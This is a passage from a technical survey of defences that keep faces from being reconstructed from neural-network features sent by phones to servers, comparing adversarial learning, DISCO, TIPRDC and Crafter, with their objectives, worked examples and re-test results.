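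In the attribute experiments, the simulated attackers performed close to chance by the end of training for all the methods, and Singh and colleagues warn that relying on them "may give a false sense of privacy". They therefore trained new attackers for their evaluation. Researchers working on text had already adopted this precaution. *Privacy-preserving Neural Representations of Text* (2018) uses one classifier to simulate the attack during training and a separate one to measure privacy once the main model is fixed.

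The strength of the simulated attacker makes a large difference. *ResSFL* (Li, Rakin and colleagues, 2022) studies a setting in which phones and a server train a network together, so an attacker can also exploit the early rounds, before the encoder has learned any resistance. A weak simulated decoder gave little protection, and a strong one needed over three times as much computation as the phone's own part of the network. A well-equipped machine therefore first trains an encoder against the strong decoder, with extra layers that squeeze the features into fewer channels. The phones start from this encoder and maintain its resistance with a small decoder, which they update only once every five steps. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photos of objects, the mean squared error of the attacker's reconstructions rose from 0.005 to 0.050, while accuracy fell by one point to 67.5%. On the faces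 of FaceScrub, the error reached only 0.021 and accuracy fell from 82.2% to 65.2%. The paper also shows that testing against a weak attacker can overstate protection. For an older defence, which trains the encoder to reduce the statistical dependence between features and image, the error was 0.051 against the weakest decoder but 0.019 against the best one.

### The re-test

Wang and colleagues rebuilt both defences to compare them with Crafter. They tested adversarial learning in the deployment scenario, though their paper lists it under the development scenario in one place. It belongs to deployment because it needs the task and the downstream model from the start. They ran each defence at three settings of its trade-off weight.

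Adversarial learning failed against the white-box latent search. On CelebA, Wang and colleagues still identified about 30% of the reconstructed faces, compared with 49.22% without protection. The defence also lowered the server's mean AUC by 0.20, two fifths of the range between chance and a perfect score. DISCO did better on LFW. On CelebA it hid identities well, but the mean AUC was around 0.55 at all three settings, so the server's predictions were close to chance.

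Singh and colleagues had reported only a small loss of accuracy, and the difference in tasks may explain much of the discrepancy. Their server predicted one attribute of each face, while the server in the re-test predicted forty. A filter can drop many channels before a smile detector fails, but predicting forty attributes probably requires most of the information in the channels.

Against the decoder and the hybrid attack, both defences at first looked better than Crafter. In some of the LFW tests of DISCO, the attacks identified no faces. Wang and colleagues then continued the decoder attack by running public photos through the protected system and training the existing decoder on the resulting pairs for another 70 rounds. Identification accuracy against DISCO on LFW rose from 0 to 47% at a setting of 0.8, to 60% at 0.6 and to 63% at 0.2. The rate against adversarial learning also rose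 on both datasets, from below Crafter's to far above it.

An attacker needs very little data for this, because the public part of LFW held only about 10,000 photos. DISCO still had some effect, since the same kind of decoder identified 92.97% of the faces when there was no defence. A company might consider halving the risk worthwhile, but it would have to tell customers that about half of the faces remain identifiable, even though its own tests had found none that were.

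Wang and colleagues left DISCO out of the continued attack on CelebA because its usefulness there was already too low. They also did not test ResSFL, so their results don't show how an encoder trained against a strong decoder would have performed.

Qiu and colleagues report that their newer attack, a block-by-block search through a face generator, also works against DISCO. *DRAG* (2025), which searches with a diffusion model (a generator that turns noise into an image in many small steps), succeeded against DISCO's weaker settings but was less effective against the strongest. Its attacker did not know which channels the filter had dropped, and those channels misled the search. This assumption favours the defence, because a dropped channel arrives at the server as a grid of zeros, which an attacker could probably spot and leave out of the comparison.

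### Why the attacker moves last

During training, the company measures the error of one particular decoder. Alice's privacy depends on the smallest error that any decoder could achieve against the released encoder:

L_rec(Enc, Dec) ≥ the minimum of L_rec(Enc, Dec′) over all decoders Dec′

The left side can be large while the right side is small. The training objective rewards the encoder for raising the left side, which it can do in two ways. It can remove information about the face, which usually hurts the task as well, or it can keep the information and change how the features encode it.

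Suppose the encoder flips the sign of every value in one channel, and f learns to flip it back. The features contain the same information as before, so task performance is unchanged, but a decoder trained on the old values now reconstructs the wrong image. With further training on the new features, the decoder will learn to correct for the flip. Real changes are less regular than this, but some results fit the pattern, such as the suspiciously good scores at the earliest cut in Xiao and colleagues' tests. Wang and colleagues likewise compare the very low face similarity that adversarial learning gets under the hybrid attack to an adversarial example, an input with small changes that mislead a network.

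During training, the decoder and encoder take turns adapting to each other, but this doesn't guarantee an encoder that resists the best possible decoder. Once the company stops training, the encoder is fixed, while an attacker can keep improving a decoder. The attacker wants to minimise the same error that the company tried to maximise, so they can resume the company's training procedure at step 2 and never go on to step 3. Wang and colleagues argue that this problem applies to every defence that pushes reconstructions away from the original photo. Crafter instead pulls them towards an average face.

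A stronger simulated attacker would narrow the gap between the two sides of the inequality, as ResSFL's results suggest. But the company would have to train that attacker nearly as far as it would go after each change to the encoder, and the training would still cover only the kinds of attack the company thought of. Neither Xiao and colleagues nor Singh and colleagues included a white-box search in training. Xiao and colleagues argued that even an attacker with the weights might prefer a decoder because it takes less computation. That was a reasonable guess about convenience, but an attacker who wants one particular face can run a few hundred optimisation steps.

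Xiao and colleagues point out that making a decoder's output uninformative does not limit what the features reveal, and that protection against every attack would require increasing the uncertainty about the photo given the features. That uncertainty is hard to calculate for images, and the decoder was a stand-in for it. More recently, *Learning Private Representations through Entropy-based Adversarial Training* (2025) steers the simulated attacker's confusion towards classes that resemble each other, so that the encoder cannot succeed with a trivial solution. This makes the encoder's task harder during training, but the encoder is still fixed once it is released.

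The company could train a new encoder whenever a better attack appears. This would not protect features that an attacker has already stored, and the company would also have to retrain f, which Wang and colleagues count among the main drawbacks of adversarial methods. If the service were already running, the company would have to replace f, send every customer a new encoder, and keep both versions going until the last phone had updated. It would have to do the same to predict a forty-first attribute, because the encoder may have learned to discard the information that the new prediction needs.

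## An encoder for tasks not yet chosen: TIPRDC

Adversarial learning and DISCO both need a known task during training. The company balances the simulated attacker's error against the task error, which stops the encoder from hiding Alice's face by discarding everything. In the development scenario, the company can't calculate a task error because it has neither trained f nor labelled any photos for it. If it trained the encoder only to defeat the attacker, the encoder could succeed by outputting the same numbers for every photo.

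Li, Duan and colleagues (2020), in *TIPRDC* (task-independent privacy-respecting data crowdsourcing), replaced the task error with a measure of how much information about the photo remains in the features. They reasoned that features that keep most of this information should serve most tasks. Volunteers tell the company which attribute they want to hide, such as their gender. The company trains an encoder to remove that attribute and keep the rest, and sends the encoder to the volunteers with its request for data.

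### Mutual information instead of task error

The mutual information between A and B, written I(A; B), is the amount by which learning one reduces uncertainty about the other. It is usually measured in bits, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If half the volunteers are women, features that reveal gender with certainty carry one bit about it. If the features carry zero bits about gender, no attacker can use them to do better than guessing.

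With X for the photo, Z for the features Enc(X) and S for the private attribute, Li and colleagues want to

minimise I(Z; S) and maximise I(X; Z | S)

The bar means "given S", so the second quantity is what the features tell about the photo to someone who already knows the private attribute. Without this condition the two goals would conflict, because a person's gender is part of the information in the photo. The second goal can also be written

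I(X; Z | S) = I(X; Z, S) − I(X; S)

The last term depends only on the photos and their labels, so the encoder can't change it. It is enough to maximise I(X; Z, S), the information that the features and the private attribute together carry about the photo.

Calculating these quantities exactly would require the probability of every possible photo, so Li and colleagues train two networks to estimate them. One is a classifier, C, that predicts the private attribute from the features. C trains to lower its cross-entropy loss, CE, which is high when C gives the right answer a low probability, and the encoder trains to raise it. The loss of the best possible classifier equals the uncertainty about S that remains after seeing the features, so a high loss from that classifier means a small leak. A weaker classifier has a higher loss, which makes the leak look smaller than it is. The simulated decoder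 in adversarial learning has the same weakness.

The other network, T, plays a matching game. It receives features, the private attribute, and either the photo that the features came from or a random other photo, X′. It learns to give a high score to true pairs and a low score to false ones, by maximising

J = average of −sp(−T(X, Z, S)) − average of sp(T(X′, Z, S))

where sp(a) = log(1 + eᵃ). If T can't tell the pairs apart, the best J it can reach is about −1.39, and J approaches 0 as T stops making mistakes. The encoder also trains to raise J, since features that are easy to match with their photo must contain a lot of information about it. Li and colleagues describe J as a lower bound on the mutual information. That is true but says little, because J is always negative and mutual information never is. J can tell the company whether one encoder probably keeps more than another, but not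 how many bits either keeps.

The encoder's full objective is to maximise

λ·CE + (1 − λ)·J

where a λ closer to 1 gives more privacy and a λ closer to 0 keeps more information. Li and colleagues first train the encoder and C together to recognise the private attribute, so that the encoder starts against a competent opponent. Then, for each batch of photos, they update C, T and the encoder in turn.

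*CutClean* (2026) identifies a flaw in training an encoder to raise a classifier's loss. The loss is highest when the classifier is confidently wrong every time, which is possible only if the features reliably encode the attribute. An attacker who noticed this would reverse the answers. CutClean instead trains the encoder to reduce an estimate of the mutual information between the classifier's output and the private labels. As the mutual information falls to zero, the best classifier does no better than always guessing the most common value.

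### Hiding gender and age

Li and colleagues tested TIPRDC on faces from CelebA and LFW, and on tweets. The encoder had four convolutional layers. After training it, they trained new classifiers on its features, some to perform the server's task and others to act as attackers.

In one CelebA test, the private attribute was whether the person looks young and the server's task was to detect grey hair. Raising λ from 0 to 1 lowered the attacker's accuracy from 81.85% to 65.63% and the server's from 91.52% to 84.36%. The server's accuracy was still fairly high at λ = 1, where J has no weight, so training against a single attribute evidently left a good deal of unrelated information in the features. Li and colleagues recommend λ = 0.9. At that setting, hiding both gender and age lowered the server's accuracy at detecting smiles only slightly, to 88.16%, compared with 90.13% and 89.33% when the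 encoder hid only one of the two.

They also checked whether an encoder trained on one collection of faces works on another, as it would have to if the company trains it before any volunteer signs up. Here the private attribute was gender, the task was to detect black hair, and λ was 0.9:

| Tested on | Encoder trained on | Server's accuracy (black hair) | Attacker's accuracy (gender) |
|---|---|---|---|
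| CelebA | CelebA | 88.98% | 58.82% |
| CelebA | LFW | 87.15% | 59.73% |
| LFW | LFW | 88.12% | 57.31% |
| LFW | CelebA | 89.27% | 56.87% |

If men and women are equally common in the test photos, the attackers did seven to ten percentage points better than random guessing. Changing the attacker's network made little difference. With three other architectures, the attacker's accuracy on gender stayed between 59.83% and 61.05%.

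These tests are sounder than the original tests of adversarial learning because the attackers were new and varied, and they support the claim that TIPRDC can largely hide one yes-or-no attribute. They provide much less evidence about faces. Li and colleagues trained a decoder to turn the features back into pictures, with gender as the private attribute, and the pictures became more informative as λ fell. But they used the decoder only as an illustration and did not measure whether anyone could recognise the person.

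### Identity as the private attribute

Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment on CelebA with identity instead of gender. They trained the encoder on photos labelled with the person's identity, and the server then used the features to train a classifier for all forty attributes. They ran TIPRDC at λ = 0.1, 0.5 and 0.8 and reported its results against attackers who had adapted to it.

At every setting, the attackers identified more than 40% of the reconstructed faces. Wang and colleagues report that TIPRDC protected volunteers less well than no defence, for which the rate was 43%. When the attacker went on training a decoder on the protected features of public photos, identification accuracy rose by more than 15 percentage points in 70 rounds. Some doubt remains because the highest λ in the re-test was 0.8, and Li and colleagues had recommended 0.9. In Li and colleagues' own tests, though,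 neighbouring settings differed only modestly, and 0.9 would have had to remove most of a very large leak to change this conclusion.

Wang and colleagues explain the failure by the fact that identity, unlike gender, has no separate part to remove, so an encoder that keeps everything else keeps identity too. In the matching game, T has to tell Alice's photo from a random one, which usually shows a stranger, and it can do this most easily by comparing the faces. J therefore tends to reward an encoder for preserving what makes Alice look different from other people. Li and colleagues' condition on S should prevent this, because T already receives the private attribute and the features gain nothing by repeating it. That works for gender, which is a single yes or no. But an identity label is an arbitrary number, and T would have to learn what each numbered person looks like from a limited set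 of photos. Keeping the face in the features is probably easier. Wang and colleagues also write the objective without the condition, as the information between features and photo. If they trained it in that form, the two halves of the objective directly contradict each other.

If the training had worked as intended, the features would hold only what somebody who already knew Alice could not predict, such as her expression, her pose, the light and the background. They would not hold the shape of her nose, so the server could not tell whether her nose is big. *Learning Private Representations through Entropy-based Adversarial Training* reports a milder version of this problem. CelebA's attributes are so closely correlated that it is hard to keep accuracy high on some and low on others, and identity is related to nearly all of them.

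In the re-test, the features kept plenty of information about the photos but did not work well for the server's tasks. Mutual information is a poor measure of usefulness, partly because it counts information about the wallpaper as much as information about a smile. It also stays the same when the features are scrambled in any reversible way, even though scrambling may make it much harder for the server to train a classifier on them.

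### When useful data can hide a secret completely

Information theorists had already asked when someone can release part of their data without revealing anything about a related secret. Calmon, Makhdoumi Kakhaki and Medard (2015), in *Fundamental limits of perfect privacy*, answered this when the data X and the secret S each take finitely many values and their joint distribution is known. The person computes Z from X, possibly with some randomness, and releases it. Calmon and colleagues proved that under perfect privacy, meaning I(Z; S) = 0, Z can still carry some information about X if and only if the smallest principal inertia component of the joint distribution is zero.

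The principal inertia components are numbers from 0 to 1 that describe how well the secret predicts various functions of the data. The smallest is zero when there is a score f(X) that varies between inputs but has the same average for every value of the secret. If everyone smiled in half of their photos, "smiling or not" would be such a score, and Alice's phone could send it without revealing anything about who she is. If she smiled in 90% of her photos and Bob in 30% of his, a smile would be evidence that the photo is hers.

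In general, if f averages zero for every person and always lies between −1 and 1, the phone can send a single random bit that is 1 with probability ½ + ½·f(X). For each person the bit is 1 exactly half the time, so it reveals nothing about identity, but it still depends on the photo. *Principal Inertia Components and Applications* (2017), an extended account of the result, shows that such an f always exists when the data can take more values than the secret. Requiring f to average zero for every person gives one equation per person and one unknown per possible photo, and there are vastly more possible photos than people. *Notes on Information-Theoretic Privacy* (2015) shows that when the secret and the data each have only two possible values and are related at all, any output that reveals nothing about the secret also reveals nothing about the data.

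So under the theorem, it is possible to send some information about a face while hiding whose it is, but the amount is guaranteed only to be above zero, and the information may be of no use to the server. Finding f also requires the exact distribution of photos for every person, which nobody has. The model assumes that the person releases data only once and that the recipient has no other information about the secret, whereas a real server may receive many photos of Alice.

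*Principal Inertia Components and Applications* also gives a limit on how much a release can contain:

I(Z; S) ≥ I(X; Z) − H(X | S)

Here H(X | S) is the information in a photo that remains unknown once you know whose face it is. Beyond this amount, each bit the features carry about the photo reveals at least one bit about identity. Photos of one person vary a great deal in light, pose and background, so H(X | S) is large, and the formula allows the features to carry a lot of information about the photo without revealing identity. But the information the server needs may itself help identify the person. If the shape of Alice's nose is the same in all her photos, any information the features carry about that shape is also information about who she is. A facial expression detector, Wang and colleagues' own example of the development scenario, would be a far easier case than the forty attributes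 they tested, because many of those attributes barely change between photos of the same person.

### Features that serve only one purpose

Calmon and colleagues fix one secret and study what else a person can release. Stadler, Kulynych and colleagues study the opposite case in *The Fundamental Limits of Least-Privilege Learning* (2024), where the features are meant to serve one task and reveal nothing else. The idea of least privilege comes from computer security, where a program should have only the access it needs for its job.

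Some leakage is unavoidable because the task's true label, Y, can itself reveal other attributes. In LFW photos, for example, the label "attractive" is correlated with gender. Stadler and colleagues therefore count only what an attacker learns beyond what Y reveals. Features Z satisfy the principle with parameter γ if, for every possible attribute S, an attacker who has both Z and Y guesses S correctly at most 2^γ times as often as one who has only Y.

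Their main theorem assumes that all the sets involved are finite and that every label has nonzero probability for every possible image. It shows that features satisfying the principle with parameter γ have a usefulness of at most γ. Usefulness here can be the mutual information between Z and Y, or the base-2 logarithm of the factor by which the features improve the best guess of Y. If features raise accuracy on the task from 50% to 90%, a factor of 1.8, there is some attribute that an attacker can guess at least 1.8 times as often with the features as without them. This holds for any encoder.

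The theorem depends heavily on the assumption that every image could have either label. The label can then make some images likelier than others but never rules one out. Under this assumption, Stadler and colleagues prove that the worst leak over all possible attributes is just as large for an attacker who already knows the label as for one who doesn't. They consider the assumption realistic for subjective labels such as "smiling". If the image fully determines the label, the theorem no longer holds, and a phone can satisfy the principle perfectly by sending only the label.

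The limit also uses a very strict definition of a leak. Suppose a phone runs the whole network and sends only one bit, "smiling" or "not smiling". Under the theorem's assumptions, even this bit doubles an attacker's chance of guessing some attribute. But that attribute may be which exact image, out of all possible images, the phone processed, and doubling a one-in-a-billion chance harms nobody. The theorem proves that some attribute leaks, but not that the attribute is sensitive or that an attacker could name Alice. Stadler and colleagues note that the trade-off might be milder if only attributes an attacker could compute efficiently were counted, but this would need different mathematics.

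Their experiments suggest that the leaks can matter in practice. For each of twelve attributes, they trained a small network on LFW photos and then tried to predict the other attributes from the network's last layer. For every task, the features improved prediction of at least one other attribute by a larger factor than they improved the task itself. For example, features trained to detect smiling helped an attacker tell whether the person was white. When Stadler and colleagues used adversarial training to hide the worst leak, it shrank, but another attribute always took its place. They call this a "whack-a-mole" effect.

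TIPRDC aims for less than this, since it tries to hide only one named attribute. The theorem does not rule that out, and Stadler and colleagues accept that restricting a single attribute is sometimes possible. Later methods, including CutClean and *PASS* (2025), have also kept to attributes named in advance. *PASS* combines TIPRDC's goal with a list of known tasks. It minimises information about the private attributes while maximising information about named useful attributes and about the original data in general, with a weight for each. A company that knows some of its future tasks could directly preserve the information they need. For tasks it hasn't thought of, it would still depend on the general term, which treats all information about the photo as equally useful.

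## Crafter: moving the features towards an average face

Adversarial learning, DISCO and TIPRDC all depend on how the company trains its model. Crafter, Wang and colleagues' own defence, leaves the client encoder and the downstream model unchanged. Alice's phone runs the ordinary encoder, then alters the features before sending them so that an attacker who inverts them gets a realistic face that belongs to nobody. The survey *Deep Learning Model Inversion Attacks and Defenses* (2025) lists Crafter among methods that perturb features.

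Because the change happens on the phone, Alice doesn't have to trust the company to remove her identity. But her phone needs a face generator to simulate an attacker. Wang and colleagues assume that a trusted party trains one on public photos and gives it to users.

### Towards a stranger instead of away from Alice

Wang and colleagues call adversarial learning a "stay-away" approach because the company pushes the simulated attacker's reconstructions away from the original photo. Their re-test showed that an attacker who keeps training a decoder can undo much of this.

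Crafter uses a "get-close" approach, which pushes the reconstructions towards an average face. An attacker already knows what faces look like in general before seeing any features. If the face reconstructed from Alice's features is close to that average, the attacker has learned little about who she is.

Crafter moves the features towards what Wang and colleagues call the average face. They use the term for the many different strangers that the generator, G, produces from random latent vectors, z_r, not for a blurred composite of many people. The public photos used to train G must not include the users.

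This choice of target is also why, according to the Crafter paper, retraining should not help an attacker. Suppose an attacker runs a photo of Carol through Crafter. The altered features point to a random stranger, and the attacker trains the attack to turn that stranger into Carol. The next example links a different stranger to Dave. Since the strangers have nothing to do with Carol or Dave, the training teaches the attack nothing useful and may damage it, much as mislabelled examples would.

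The argument holds if the link between the photo and the stranger is truly random. It is weaker when applied to a decoder, which works from the features and not from the stranger's face. Crafter keeps the features close to the originals so that the server can use them, and a retrained decoder could learn to exploit any remaining trace of Carol. Only tests can show how much remains, and Wang and colleagues ran several against attackers who knew the defence.

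### The objective

Crafter solves one minimisation problem inside another. The inner problem is the attacker's latent search, applied to the altered features, F, instead of the original ones:

z*(F) = the z that minimises ‖F − Enc(G(z))‖²

The outer problem is the phone's. It looks for the F that minimises

L_p(z*(F)) + β·L_u(F)

where the privacy loss, L_p, is the distance between the reconstructed faces G(z*(F)) and the average faces G(z_r), and the utility loss, L_u, is the distance between F and the original features, Enc(X). The weight β sets the balance. A high β keeps the features nearly unchanged, and a low β lets them move further to hide the face. (In their conference talk, Wang and colleagues multiply the privacy loss by β instead, so its effect is reversed.)

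Wang and colleagues' privacy loss compares two collections of faces using the earth mover's distance. This treats one collection as piles of earth and the other as holes, and measures the least work needed to fill the holes, where work is the amount of earth multiplied by the distance it travels. *t-Closeness* (Li, Li and Venkatasubramanian, 2007) uses it to compare salaries in published tables. In its example, salaries in the whole table are spread evenly from 3,000 to 11,000 in steps of 1,000. One group earns 3,000, 4,000 and 5,000, and another earns 6,000, 8,000 and 11,000. Many standard measures put both groups at the same distance from the whole table, because each covers three of the nine values. By the earth mover's distance, the first group is 3,000 away and the second about 1,300, because the first group's salaries are all at the low end.

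For faces, Wang and colleagues took the idea from image restoration, where researchers judge whether restored pictures look natural by measuring how far they lie, as a collection, from natural pictures. Nobody can check every way of moving earth between two collections of images, so they use an equivalent formula:

L_p = the largest value, over all permitted D, of: average of D(G(z_r)) − average of D(G(z*(F)))

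The function D, called the discriminator, gives each image a score. The scores of any two images may differ by no more than the distance between the images. Without this limit, multiplying all scores by a thousand would multiply the measured distance between the two collections by a thousand. In practice, D is a small neural network that the phone trains to score average faces high and reconstructed faces low. A penalty on slopes other than 1 keeps it roughly within the limit. If even a well-trained D can't give the two collections different average scores, the collections are close together.

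### Why the utility loss needs no task

The utility loss measures only how far the features have moved. It uses no labels or downstream model, so Alice's phone can calculate it without knowing what the server does. The same method can therefore serve both scenarios. In the deployment scenario, the downstream model f already works on the original features, and Wang and colleagues expect it to tolerate small changes. In the development scenario, the server trains a new f on the altered features, which are still close to those of a general-purpose encoder.

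Because the loss is so simple, it treats all changes of the same size alike, whether or not they affect the server's answer. A small change in one direction may affect a network's output much more than a large change in another. Crafter's changes are also related to the task, because they pull a face towards typical faces and a big nose makes a face less typical. A company could measure these effects with its own f, but Alice doesn't have f, and in the development scenario nobody does yet.

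### An example with single numbers

This constructed example illustrates the trade-off with a face that is a single latent number, z. Alice's face is z = 4 and the average face is z = 0. Passing z through the generator and then the encoder multiplies it by 0.5, so Alice's original feature is 2. An attacker who receives a feature F solves 0.5·z = F to get z* = 2F.

The privacy loss in this example is the squared distance from the average face, z*², and the utility loss is the squared distance (F − 2)². The phone therefore minimises

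(2F)² + β·(F − 2)²

which is smallest at F = 2β/(4 + β).

| Setting | Feature sent, F | Attacker's face, z* | Privacy loss | Utility loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 2 | 4 | 16 | 0 |
| β = 10 | 1.43 | 2.86 | 8.16 | 0.33 |
| β = 1 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 2.56 |

At β = 10, the feature moves by 0.57 and the privacy loss falls by about half. At β = 1, the face the attacker reconstructs is close to average, but the feature has shrunk to a fifth of its original value. If the server had to decide whether the feature is above 1, its answer would stay the same at β = 10 but change at β = 1.

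Every change in F moves the attacker's face twice as far, because 1/0.5 = 2. This ratio largely decides whether Crafter can work. The next table keeps β at 10 and Alice's face at 4, and varies how strongly the encoder responds to z:

| Encoder multiplies z by | Original feature | Feature sent | Change in feature | Attacker's face, z* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 1.43 | 0.57 | 2.86 |
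| 2 | 8.00 | 7.80 | 0.20 | 3.90 |

With the weakest response, a change of 0.36 moves the face almost all the way to the average. With the strongest, the face hardly moves, because each step towards the average would shift the feature by twice as much. Crafter needs features in which a small change makes the attacker reconstruct a very different face.

Wang and colleagues expect to find such changes in real networks because the encoder and the generator are complex and highly nonlinear. They borrow the idea of a feature collision from research on poisoned training data, where someone makes an image whose features nearly match those of a very different image. With 16,384 feature values, many small changes can also combine to mislead the inversion.

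The example also shows why the destination should be random. If it is always 0, the phone shrinks every feature by the same factor. At β = 10, an attacker who runs a few of their own photos through the system can work out that factor and multiply 1.43 by 1.4 to recover the original 2. If the phone instead picks a new destination each time and happens to pick 1, an attacker who scales the feature back up in the same way puts Alice's face at 4.4 when β = 10 and at 8 when β = 1. The random destination protects her against this attack only when the phone moves the feature far enough toward that destination.

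### Differentiating through the attacker's search

To improve F step by step, the phone has to calculate how each loss changes when F changes. This is simple for the utility loss, which depends on F directly. The privacy loss depends on F only through z*, the result of a search that takes hundreds of steps.

*Optimizing Millions of Hyperparameters by Implicit Differentiation* (Lorraine, Vicol and Duvenaud, 2019) deals with the same difficulty in tuning neural networks. A training setting such as weight decay, which penalises large weights, affects the error on new data only through the weights that training arrives at. The paper uses the implicit function theorem, which needs only those final weights. Differentiating through every training step would mean storing all the steps, so the memory required would grow with their number.

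At the end of the attacker's search, the inversion loss L_inv = ‖F − Enc(G(z))‖² has zero slope in z. If F changes slightly, z* must move by just enough to bring the slope back to zero. This gives the derivative

∂z*/∂F = −[∂²L_inv/∂z²]⁻¹ · ∂²L_inv/∂z∂F

The matrix in brackets, the Hessian, describes how fast the slope changes as z moves, and the last factor describes how fast it changes as F moves. In the example, L_inv = (F − 0.5z)², so the slope in z is 0.5z − F. The Hessian is 0.5, the last factor is −1, and the derivative is 1/0.5 = 2, as before.

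For a real generator with 500 latent numbers, the Hessian is a table of 500 by 500 numbers for each photo, and the phone would have to calculate and invert it again after every change to F. Crafter approximates the inverse with the Neumann series, which Lorraine and colleagues also used:

A⁻¹ = α·[I + (I − αA) + (I − αA)² + (I − αA)³ + …]

Here A is the Hessian, I is the identity matrix, which leaves any vector unchanged, and α is a small positive number. In the example, where A = 0.5, setting α = 1 gives the series 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …, which approaches 2. The phone doesn't have to write out the Hessian, because it needs only its products with vectors, which standard software can calculate directly. Wang and colleagues use 150 such products. Writing out the Hessian one column at a time would take 500 products for each CelebA photo and 3,000 for each LFW photo, because the LFW latent vectors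 are longer.

The series converges only if α is small enough, and *Nystrom Method for Accurate and Scalable Implicit Differentiation* (2023) identifies this sensitivity as a weakness of the approach. If α is very small and the phone stops the series early, the sum is too small. With Wang and colleagues' default of α = 0.001 and 150 steps, the series in the example reaches only about 0.15 instead of 2. The phone then underestimates how much changing F moves the attacker's face, and at β = 1 it settles at F = 1.55 instead of 0.4, with the attacker's face at 3.1 instead of 0.8.

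The real system isn't necessarily this far off. The inversion loss of a real encoder sums thousands of squared differences, so its Hessian may be much larger, which would make the series converge faster. But the truncated series always underestimates the effect of latent directions that hardly influence the features. The balance between privacy and usefulness therefore depends on α and the number of steps as well as β.

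The theorem also requires that the simulated search has reached a minimum and that the Hessian is invertible there. Even then, it describes only how that minimum moves. A latent search can end in different places depending on its random start, so an attacker who starts elsewhere may reach a face that the phone's simulated search did not find.

### The algorithm step by step

The phone works on a batch of photos, X, using the company's encoder and the generator from the trusted party:

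1. It sets F to the original features, Enc(X), and draws one random latent vector for each photo. These vectors define the average faces.
2. It simulates the attacker by searching, for each photo, for the latent vector z* whose face best explains the current F.
3. It trains the discriminator for several rounds. In each round it picks some reconstructed faces and some average faces, and adjusts D to score the average faces higher and the reconstructed ones lower, while the slope penalty keeps D within its limit.
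4. It calculates the privacy loss as minus the average score of the reconstructed faces. It can leave out the scores of the average faces because they do not depend on F.
5. It calculates how this loss changes with z*, which gives a vector, and multiplies that vector by the approximate inverse Hessian.
6. It multiplies the result by the last factor in the theorem's formula, with the minus sign, to find how the privacy loss changes with F. It then adds β times the corresponding change in the utility loss.
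7. It moves F a small step in the direction that lowers the total.
8. It returns to step 2 and repeats until F settles, then sends F to the server.

In step 5, the phone runs a separate loop. It keeps a vector v and a running total p, both starting as the vector it needs to multiply. In each round, it subtracts α times the product of the Hessian and v from v, then adds the new v to p. After the last round, it returns α·p. The algorithm printed by Wang and colleagues omits the starting value of v, but they adapted it from Lorraine and colleagues, whose version starts v and p at the same value.

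In step 5 of the example, multiplying the gradient 2·z* = 8 by the derivative, 2, gives a privacy gradient of 16. The utility gradient is zero at first because F has not moved. After a step of 0.01 times the gradient, F is 1.84 and the attacker's face is 3.68. At β = 10, the privacy gradient is then 14.72 and the utility gradient is −3.2, so F keeps falling, but more slowly. The gradients cancel at F = 1.43.

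Wang and colleagues ran 500 rounds of crafting in their timing tests, which took about half a minute or more per image on a desktop graphics card.

The earth mover's distance compares collections, so the algorithm needs a batch of photos, and one test used a batch of 64. If Alice sends a single selfie, her collection has only one face. The face closest on average to a whole crowd is a typical one, so her features would move towards much the same point each time. As the example showed, a shift towards a fixed point is easier to undo.

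### Searching for the face instead of the features

The implicit derivative is necessary only because the phone changes F and the face follows. Wang and colleagues also tried the reverse, a variant called Crafter-z. The phone changes the latent vector z directly and sends the features of the generated face, F = Enc(G(z)). It minimises

L_p(z) + β·‖Enc(G(z)) − Enc(X)‖

starting from the z that an attacker would find for the unprotected photo. Every quantity is now an ordinary function of z, and the phone needs neither the simulated search in each round nor the inverse Hessian.

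In their tests on CelebA, the results depended mainly on the step size of the optimisation:

| Step size | β | Identified by latent search | Identified by decoder | Mean AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 20 | 34.11% | 10.16% | 0.913 |
| 0.0001 | 50 | 35.94% | 10.94% | 0.910 |
| 0.0005 | 20 | 9.89% | 7.03% | 0.780 |
| 0.0005 | 50 | 7.81% | 3.13% | 0.812 |
| 0.001 | 20 | 5.73% | 2.34% | 0.719 |
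| 0.001 | 50 | 2.86% | 2.34% | 0.732 |

Raising β from 20 to 50 should have kept the features closer to the originals and exposed more faces, but at the two larger step sizes it exposed fewer or the same number. On LFW the results also clustered by step size. A minimisation that reaches its best point should give the same result whatever the step size, so the runs had probably stopped early or ended in different local minima. Wang and colleagues conclude that Crafter-z is hard to control and usually offers a worse trade-off than Crafter, although it did about as well against the decoder on CelebA.

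Crafter-z also has a worse trade-off because it can send only features that the encoder produces from one of the generator's faces, while Crafter can send any features. Suppose the encoder in the example outputs a second number, which is 1 for Alice's photo and 0 for every face the generator can make. It might indicate an earring that the generator can't draw. The attacker's search finds the same z* whatever the second number is, so Crafter leaves it at 1. At β = 10, Crafter sends (1.43, 1). Crafter-z can lead the attacker to the same face only by sending (1.43, 0), so the server loses the information about the earring.

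The second number is a risk as well as an advantage. The phone's simulated attacker can't use it, but a decoder trained on pairs of photos and features could learn what a 1 in that position means, and so could an attacker with a better generator. If the second number recorded the shape of Alice's ears, Crafter would have sent it unprotected. Crafter hides only what its own generator can reconstruct, so Wang and colleagues' claim that the protection carries over to other attackers depends on how much identifying information the generator can't reconstruct.

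### Perceptual inversion indistinguishability

Wang and colleagues turn the privacy loss into a formal measure, perceptual inversion indistinguishability (PII). Let M be a system that alters features. It satisfies PII with parameter ε if

EMD(faces reconstructed from M(private photos), faces reconstructed from M(public photos)) ≤ ε

where EMD is the earth mover's distance and the latent search through the generator G does the reconstructing. For Crafter, they use the average faces, G(z_r), as the second collection. A smaller ε means that an attacker's reconstructions of users look more like faces in general.

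Differences in lighting alone could make the two collections look far apart, so Crafter adjusts the average faces to have the same mean and variance of pixel values as the users' photos. Wang and colleagues estimate the distance from samples because they cannot calculate it exactly.

*Crafter* compares PII with two established measures. The US standards agency NIST describes differential privacy as a technology that quantifies the risk to individuals when their information appears in a dataset. A randomised procedure satisfies it with parameter ε if, for any two datasets that differ in one person's data, no result is more than e^ε times as likely with one as with the other. At ε = 0.1, including one person's data makes any result at most about 10.5% more likely. The guarantee holds for every possible dataset, however the data are distributed, which makes it very strong but hard to achieve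 (*PAC Privacy*, 2022).

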